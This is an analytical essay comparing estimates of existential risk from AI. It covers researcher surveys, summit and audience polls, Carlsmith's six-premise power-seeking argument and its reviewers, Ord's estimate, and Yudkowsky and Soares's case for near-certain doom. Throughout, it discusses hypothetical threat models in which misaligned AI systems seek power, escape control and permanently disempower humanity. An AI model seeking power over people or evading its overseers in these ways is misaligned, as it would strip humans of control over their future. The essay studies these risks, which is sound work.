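|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, at any date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 100-year: the same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Loss of control: human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment, at any date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
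| Five-outcome: the long-run impact is "extremely bad", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

Respondents disagreed so widely that the median answer of 5% to the general question can't be read as a shared view among AI researchers. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to that question ran from 0% to 70%, so one respondent in twenty gave 70% or more. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report a gap of 19 percentage points between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Since the 25th percentile can't be below 0% or above the median, the 75th must lie between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of respondents therefore put the risk at roughly one in five or higher.

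Some of the people who gave high numbers were optimists. On the five-outcome question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### A narrower question with a higher median

The median probability of human extinction from losing control of an advanced AI system was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd because the general question covers loss of control as well as other cases, such as someone deliberately using AI to kill everyone. A consistent group of people should therefore give loss of control the same probability or a lower one.

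Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the two means. The difference was 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, calculated from the spread and number of the answers. Random assignment alone would produce a gap that large, about 2.7 standard errors, less than one time in a hundred. The question about loss of control also drew higher answers in 2022, when its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question.

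The most likely reason is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer event that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" had to think of a way those advances could lead to extinction, while the loss-of-control wording included one. Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI.

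But the doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it was. The mean rose by only about a fifth, and the share of people answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%. That small shift was enough to move the median from 5% to 10% because very few people gave answers in between. On the general question, at least half the respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% between those values.

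The five-outcome question produced a lower mean than the general question, 9% compared with 16.2%, although two differences should have raised it. The five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction and disempowerment. The medians were the same, so the difference comes mostly from the people who gave high answers. The format may explain it, because respondents had to make five probabilities add up to 100%. Someone inclined to give extinction 50% would have noticed how little that left for the other four outcomes, while a question about extinction alone doesn't prompt them to think about the alternatives.

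If so, the mean is less robust than the median, since a change of format nearly halved it.

Wording had far larger effects on the same researchers' forecasts of timing. They gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The question format also mattered. Answers from respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing implied a date 17 years away, while answers from those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. The extinction answers are fairly stable by comparison, although that may only mean that people have a stock answer for questions about unlikely disasters.

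### Why the median stays at 5%

Five per cent is a natural answer for someone who thinks a risk is small but worth taking seriously, so many respondents might have given a much lower number if they had thought about it harder. In the XPT organisers' experiment on college graduates, the low estimates came when people answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples that included the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

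AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Rounding also could not explain the many answers of 10%, 20% or 50%. If people who answered 5% typically meant a tiny fraction of a per cent, then plenty of respondents would have real estimates above 10% and hardly any would have estimates around 5%, which would be strange. Grace also points out that people who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably seen other examples of small risks, did not give lower numbers.

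These are good reasons to think that 5% does not stand for one in a million, but not that it differs meaningfully from 3% or 7%. Respondents chose from a handful of round numbers, and the median can only be a number that people chose.

A median like that can also stay the same while opinions change. On the five-outcome question, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

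The median has also varied between surveys. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 AI researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019, and Grace and colleagues report that the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, rather than 5%. Zhang's survey and Grace's 2022 survey both drew their samples from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, so the populations were similar. Researchers may have become more worried between the two surveys, or the difference may be due to chance, since people in both samples had vague and varied opinions.

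The 2022 round was smaller, with 738 respondents, and took place before the release of ChatGPT. Over the following year, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Their answers to the extinction questions barely changed. The mean for the general question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. The researchers may have thought that the danger depends on what the machines are like and not on when they arrive. Or they may have given a general impression of the risk, which they don't recalculate when their other beliefs change. In either case, the rapid progress since 2023 may not have raised their estimates.

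### Criticisms of the survey

In January 2024 many newspapers reported on a survey in which researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* called the survey speculative and suggested it may have been biased towards an alarmist view.

Part of the trouble was that headlines left out disempowerment. Nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and AI Impacts lists this among the survey's real weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those. Nobody's probability of extinction can exceed their probability of extinction or disempowerment, so the median for extinction alone can't have been above 5% and was probably lower. That would put these researchers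 close to the XPT's AI experts, whose median for extinction by 2100 was 3%.

Other critics pointed to the 15% response rate. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only around 10%. By the latter standard, 15% is respectable, but the views of the other 85% of invited researchers are unknown.

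It's worth working out how different those people would have to be to change the result. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Suppose that only 48% of the non-respondents would have done so:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% ≈ 49.5%

Fewer than half of all the invited researchers would then have given 5% or more, so a modest difference of ten percentage points would be enough to put the true median below 5%. The median would probably not fall far, perhaps to the 2% that Zhang and colleagues found, but the exact figure of 5% is less certain than the sample size suggests.

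AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. These people had at most discussed the subject a few times, so worry about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. This is the best evidence that the result doesn't come from worried people being keener to take part, though it can't rule out that some researchers stayed away because they disapprove of such surveys. In the 2024 round, the invitation included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only twelve did, and two of them gave as one reason that they didn't want to encourage things like campaigns to slow AI down.

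Few respondents skipped the questions on extinction or abandoned the survey, though another complaint was that sceptical researchers might have done so. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who left early or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. The impression that few people answered arose because the researchers had divided the respondents among three versions of the question.

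The team checked for leading questions by asking volunteers to think aloud while answering. Half the respondents also saw questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before any about extinction. The loss-of-control answers show that wording still had an influence, but it shifted the mean by a few percentage points, which is much less than the disagreement among respondents.

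### Surveys that suggest researchers are unconcerned

A larger survey seems to contradict ESPAI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers and concludes that they are not concerned. Grace of AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, argues that the London survey's methods were weaker, because its response rate was 4% and about a fifth of the completed questionnaires were excluded.

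The two results may not conflict, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about problems that are already here. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. More than half the respondents also thought that people's fears about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Headlines about a 5% chance of doom and headlines about unworried experts can therefore both come from surveying the same group.

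Attitudes towards the speed of AI development are equally hard to translate into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone might want this because they put the chance of extinction at 30%, or because they put it at 1% and think that is too high. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Opinion may have moved towards caution since then, but the two surveys used different questions and different respondents.

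### Groups selected for concern

Other surveys have gone to people who, unlike authors at AI conferences, have a particular reason to be worried about extinction. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who allowed the organisers to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

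The least worried person at the summit gave the same answer as the median AI researcher did in 2023. On ESPAI's five-outcome question, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%.

People who think a risk is negligible rarely build a career on reducing it, so a high median at such a meeting was predictable. The organisers' choice of guests narrowed the range of views further. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, encouraged them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the poll as what the field's leaders think. The organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature and that many had probably answered the poll before reading them. Another commenter thought that some of the most pessimistic people in the field were missing, which could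 have lowered the median.

Unlike ESPAI's question, the summit question also did not require AI to be the cause, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics counted too, and at least one attendee was thinking mainly of nuclear war. The broader wording probably raised the answers by only a few percentage points. In the XPT, the experts' median for extinction from all causes was only three percentage points above the AI experts' median for extinction from AI.

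The word "disempowerment" may have mattered more. The ESPAI question specified a loss of power about as severe as extinction, but the summit question described it only as "permanent". One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much likelier, but was not sure it would be bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if AI systems ran things according to human preferences. The XPT's specialists in existential risk, a similar group, gave a median of 4.75% for extinction alone. Much of the gap between that and the summit's 25% could come from futures in which people survive but no longer decide what happens.

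Summit attendees who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected date accounted for about 6% of the variation in their answers.

People in a group like this may also tailor their answers to the audience. In a comment under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, one person recalled feeling uneasy about giving their genuine probabilities in a similar survey the year before. They had also noticed that they gave lower probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon to people who might find high ones off-putting. Among worried colleagues, respondents could instead feel pressure to give higher probabilities. Anonymity helps, unless respondents are thinking about how outsiders will read the group's median.

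### An audience at Harvard

The highest group estimate comes from the audience at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's beliefs before and after the talk. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both questionnaires. Before the talk, their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range.

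Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's general question but made two changes that matter. They told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could give a much higher answer under that assumption. Suppose that intervention, if it came, would remove the danger completely, and let *q* be the chance that it comes:

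unconditional risk = (1 − *q*) × risk if unimpeded

An estimate of 50% under the assumption would match an unconditional 5% only if *q* were 90%. Few people can have been that confident that intervention would be effective. If they thought the chance of effective intervention was 50%, an answer of 50% would correspond to an unconditional 25%, which is still five times the median among AI researchers.

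The other change was that people chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest was "under 5%" and the middle one was 40% to 60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". Someone who would have written 5% had to choose the range from 5% to 20%, which Kestin and Soares counted as 12.5%. People with no firm view may also have chosen the middle option because it looked like the ordinary answer. Both effects would push the average up.

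Another question in the same survey better shows how unusual this audience was. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the exact words of a well-known 2023 public statement. Before the talk, 93% agreed. When pollsters put the same sentence to American voters in 2023, 70% agreed, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 only about 40% did. Since the wording was identical, the gap must come from who answered and when. People who attend an evening lecture about a book with that title are not typical even of their own university.

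This table compares the three groups on their closest questions.

| Group and date | Answers | Outcome and condition | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment by AI, any date | 5% | 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | 89 | As for ESPAI, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

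The median rises from 5% in one group to about 50% in another, while changes of wording within ESPAI moved it by at most five percentage points. Selection is not responsible for the whole increase, because the wording differs more between the three surveys than within ESPAI, and the first survey came before the other two by more than two years of AI progress. But it is hard to see how selection could be responsible for less than half.

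### Whether concern follows from knowledge

The worried groups may know more about the arguments, which would be a reason to trust their higher estimates. ESPAI offers a cleaner test of whether knowledge explains the gap, because its respondents all came from the same population and answered the same questions. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. That difference is real but small compared with the 25% at the summit.

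An appendix to the ESPAI paper contains a stronger version of this result, which is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, which would put the group's median above 10%. But the next table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more. Unless the two tables define the group differently, at least one of them is wrong.

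Even the difference between 5% and 9% has two possible explanations. Studying the arguments may convince people that the danger is greater, or people who already fear the danger may be more likely to study the arguments. The Harvard event provides some evidence that hearing the arguments does raise estimates. After a talk and discussion lasting about an hour, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, none of whom lowered their estimates. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

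The newcomers had heard a persuasive speaker argue one side, with a moderator raising objections, and then answered the same question again. Some may have felt expected to give a higher answer. The XPT participants spent four months reading arguments from both sides and hardly changed their estimates, so the 12-point shift in one evening probably had more to do with how easily newcomers change their estimates than with the strength of the case.

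Conference authors are not a neutral benchmark either. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates, because someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to work on improving it. Researchers may also have good technical grounds for thinking the problem solvable. A survey that records only probabilities, without the reasoning behind them, can't separate these explanations.

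## Estimates calculated from explicit arguments

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the risk at 5%, which was also the median answer among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The researchers only had to give a number, but Carlsmith published an argument with a probability for each step, so readers who disagree with his total can find the step they think is wrong and change it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

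In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals could have a reason to take and keep it.

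The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
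| High-impact failure: some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at only 40% because developers just need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thought testing would expose many bad systems before release. He did expect it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humanity permanently losing control. Governments that had seen such damage might ban or restrict the systems responsible.

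Hadshar lists the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his first four premises, about 14%, beside the XPT's forecasts of catastrophe, which is a much worse outcome. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, so AI could meet his $1 trillion threshold without coming close to killing 10% of humanity, the XPT's threshold for catastrophe.

Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. Raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 60% increases the total to 11.6%, while lowering both to 20% reduces it to 1.3%. That is a ninefold range from moving two guesses by 20 points in either direction, and it would be hard to prove that 40% is a better guess than 60% for either of them.

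Faster AI progress would raise the total only modestly, to 7.9% if arrival were certain. Certainty about incentives as well would raise it to 9.9%. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his estimate to above 10%. Certainty about both premises would not quite reach that figure, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about the later steps.

Carlsmith never put much weight on the exact figure of 5%. Low guesses for every premise gave him about 1% and high guesses about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The 5% also includes some allowance for the argument as a whole being mistaken, since detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He called his attempt to include these doubts hazy.

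### Twelve reviewers of the same argument

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which then sent it to outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy used its *Alignment report reviewer questions* to ask them for their own rough probabilities. The twelve public reviews are a natural experiment, since all the reviewers had read the same argument and nearly all of them broke the risk down in the same way.

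The reviewers' estimates for existential catastrophe by 2070 run from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to above 77%, from Nate Soares. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest. The middle two are 2%, from an anonymous software engineer, and 3.5%, from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, so Carlsmith's 5% was a little above the median.

The table shows some of these answers, along with those of superforecasters whom the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked about the same premises.

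| Who answered | Arrival | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
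| Joe Carlsmith, April 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 400 and disempowerment for a factor of 80, while the other four premises together account for a factor of only about 7.

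With Thorstad excluded, no single premise explains the spread. Lifland's total is 75 times Garfinkel's, although they differ by at most a factor of five on any premise. On all six premises, Garfinkel's estimate was at or below Carlsmith's and Lifland's was at or above it, so the modest differences multiplied. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave a number for every premise, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the total. Arrival accounts for a fifth, high-impact failure for a sixth, and incentives for almost none.

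Thorstad has since set out part of his case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire things like power. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity. If he is right, Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty may well be too high. But the claim could still be true, so the lack of a good argument for it is not enough to justify lowering 40% to 0.1%.

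More surprisingly, the superforecasters' probabilities for arrival, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their probabilities for the remaining three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that people will build powerful AI that is hard to align, but they expected people to contain it. They also doubted that losing power to AI would necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Whether it would be depends partly on what makes a future good, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't help much in judging that.

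The individual numbers are rough. Open Philanthropy had asked reviewers only for "a loose sense" of their views, and one anonymous academic, whose total was below 0.001%, may have misread the catastrophe premise. The researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, then decided he had underestimated the chance of high-impact failure and moved to about 4%. He considered the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

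### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. One of his complaints about the report was that long lists of premises lead people to give low totals, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Assigning a 50% chance to each stage put Trump's overall chance below 2%. By late March he had passed four stages, and the same reasoning put his chance at 25%, while prediction markets put it at 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. The low starting figure may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people. Silver's mistake was probably to assign 50% to each of the last two stages even for a candidate who had already passed four, since passing those four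 would show that Trump was much stronger than people had thought.

Carlsmith discusses the same danger. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. They are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so every extra premise lowers the overall estimate. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't reach an overall estimate above about 26% with six premises, or about 11% with ten.

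The reply is that the multiplication itself is correct. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and this holds for any number of stages. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman for estimating in this way whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied, in a note added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that each of his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes really do require many things to happen, and that a short argument can hide this.

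As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The superforecasters provide a better test because their total didn't come from multiplying the group's answers. Their probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but their stated total was 1%. Like Kokotajlo's answers, this fits the idea that multiplying lowers the result. But part of the gap may be a statistical artefact, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. The conjunction fallacy may also have inflated the direct judgements.

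The gap is a factor of 1.5 in one of these two cases and 5 in the other. That matters to anyone choosing between 1% and 5%, but it explains very little of a four-million-fold spread.

### Routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out

Carlsmith's total covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves. He left out people who use AI to seize power or do enormous harm, and AI systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He also thought some power-seeking scenarios would not fit all six premises, and would have added a percentage point or two for them.

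Lifland's review gives some idea of how much this matters. He estimated 30% for Carlsmith's argument and 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give no probability in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but they think no single multiplication can cover every route, because the routes need different conditions. For example, an AI that escapes control has to be able to act on its own, while a person could do severe harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

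*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) instead lists four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the technology stalls or because people ban it. If it does become powerful, its goals might stop it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The probability of doom is the chance that all four fail, again found by multiplying conditional probabilities. It is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of failing, and about 66% if each has a 90% chance.

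The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the two methods err in opposite directions. A list of routes to doom will probably miss some, so it gives a lower bound on the probability of doom. A list of routes to survival will probably miss some too, so it gives an upper bound. For example, he suggests, it might leave out a world with many powerful AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. He recommends using both methods. If the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

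These are bounds only if the individual probabilities are right. Adding omitted routes can only raise an estimate, but giving the steps lower probabilities can reduce it a great deal. Carlsmith also describes his total as a lower bound, yet the superforecasters' estimate of 1% is well below it because they thought the steps were less likely.

A recent model by two economists includes a second route explicitly. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (*p₁*), that it takes over the important decisions (*p₂*), that its goals are misaligned with human interests (*p₃*), and that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when they later prove harmful (*p₄*). Then

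p(doom) = *p₁p₂p₃* + *p₁p₂*(1 − *p₃*)*p₄*

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner get almost the same total from a different set of beliefs, in which powerful AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over.

They chose the four probabilities to reproduce totals that well-known people had already stated, so the numbers are not evidence for any particular level of risk. They also warn readers not to attribute the steps to those people. The formula treats every takeover by a misaligned AI as doom, whereas Carlsmith gave a similar step 95% and the superforecasters gave it 40%.

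### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord argues for his estimate without calculating it. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in ten from AI and one in six from all causes, including AI. Growiec and Prettner repeat these figures as probabilities of human extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome with an earlier deadline.

The worried group in the adversarial collaboration argued from humans' power over less intelligent species, and Carlsmith lists Ord among the writers who do the same. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are smarter than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

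An argument like this has no separate steps for readers to adjust, so someone who finds it half as convincing as Ord does can't work out whether to believe 5% or 1%. Ord offered his figures as the right order of magnitude and said they could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. That range is narrow for this subject, since Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor, also for 2120, of 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

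Ord described his probabilities as the confidence that humanity should have "in light of our best evidence", so his one in ten is best read as an all-things-considered estimate. He had also argued in earlier work that people should allow for the possibility that their arguments are wrong, and his estimate presumably includes that allowance.

### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Yudkowsky does not expect governments to prevent it from being built, so his unconditional estimate is nearly as high as his conditional one.

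The argument starts from the premise that developers of AI systems can reward the behaviour they want but can't choose the goals a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who care about many other things. A superintelligent AI would pursue its strange goals in ways nobody had foreseen. Humans would be an obstacle to most such goals because they use resources and might interfere. The AI would win the resulting conflict about as reliably as a strong chess program beats a person, and nobody would get a second try.

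The high number depends heavily on whether humanity needs one thing to go right or many. Suppose there are five safeguards, each with an independent 70% chance of working. If any one of them is enough, the chance of doom is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five have to work, it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Soares thought Carlsmith had the structure backwards and should have listed the things humanity must achieve to survive. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland similarly thinks that asking how to avoid a catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely, leads people to underestimate the risk.

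A blogger who reviewed the book in 2025 treated the safeguards as alternatives, and got a low number. The reviewer gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and a 70% chance that better methods work if it doesn't. If those all fail, there is a 60% chance that a near miss frightens people into shutting the systems down, and a 20% chance that AI can't defeat humanity anyway:

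0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

This estimate covers only misaligned AI and has no deadline. The reviewer gave a higher probability, about 8%, to AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

Growiec and Prettner agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on the structure, writing that there is one way to specify the right goals and many ways to get them wrong. If survival requires solving ten independent problems, a 74% chance of solving each one still leaves a 95% chance of doom. But the problems are unlikely to be independent, because developers careful and skilled enough to solve one are more likely to solve the others. In the extreme case, where they solve either all ten or none, the same 74% leaves a 26% chance of doom. The multiple-stage fallacy applies here too, because a pessimist who keeps adding problems, and never gives more than a 75% chance of solving one, will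 predict disaster whatever the facts are.

A large number of possible bad goals doesn't make a bad goal likely either. *Counting Arguments and AI* compares this reasoning to arguing that a phone's autocorrect can't work because it could choose so many wrong words. Autocorrect does better than chance because it doesn't choose at random, and training doesn't choose an AI's goals at random either. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need evidence that training in particular produces bad goals. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their main chapter on this has an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but practically no research on real systems.

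Near-certainty also depends heavily on the claim that there is only one chance. If each attempt had just a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts would give a 40% chance that at least one succeeded, even if no one learned from the failures. A commenter on *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* separates two claims that Yudkowsky often seems to treat as one. The first is that developers must succeed the first time they build an AI capable of taking over. The second is that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before then. The first is easy to accept, since a successful takeover would be final. But near-certainty also requires something like the second, because engineers who have learned enough from weaker systems could have a good chance of succeeding on that first attempt.

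Yudkowsky also doubts that people will make a serious effort. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, cites his April 2022 statement that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Soares, in his review of Carlsmith, also expected civilisation to respond so incompetently that people could fail to solve the problem even if it weren't very difficult.

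That review makes it possible to measure which steps carry the high number. Soares gave 85% for arrival, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for the last step, that misaligned systems, once deployed, cause an existential catastrophe. These are almost exactly the three premises of Carlsmith's shorter version, where his figures were 65%, 35% and 20%. Putting Carlsmith's figures into Soares's calculation one at a time gives these totals:

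| Step changed to Carlsmith's figure | Soares's total falls from 77% to |
|---|---|
| Arrival | 59% |
| Alignment difficulty | 28% |
| Catastrophe once misaligned systems are deployed | 16% |

The last step makes the most difference. It is also the step on which the superforecasters, who thought alignment difficulty more likely than Carlsmith did, disagreed with the pessimists.

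## Probabilities stated by named individuals

Most figures reported in newspapers come without a list of premises. Someone gives a number in an interview or a post on X, other people copy it into a table of p(doom) values, and readers of the table can't tell what question the person was answering. Many of the figures match what the person said, but others refer to a different outcome from the one reported, and a few are not the person's own estimate.

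Most of the older figures below come from two lists, and the rest come from interviews and posts discussed later in this section. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives quotations with the year of each. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft last edited in December 2023, describes what each person was estimating.

| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon |
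|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Above 80% | "p(doom)", undefined | None |
| Andrew Critch, AI safety researcher | 2023 | 80% | Humanity does not survive | 50 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom", undefined | None |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2024 | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | Explicitly undefined |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 10 years after powerful AI |
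| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years |
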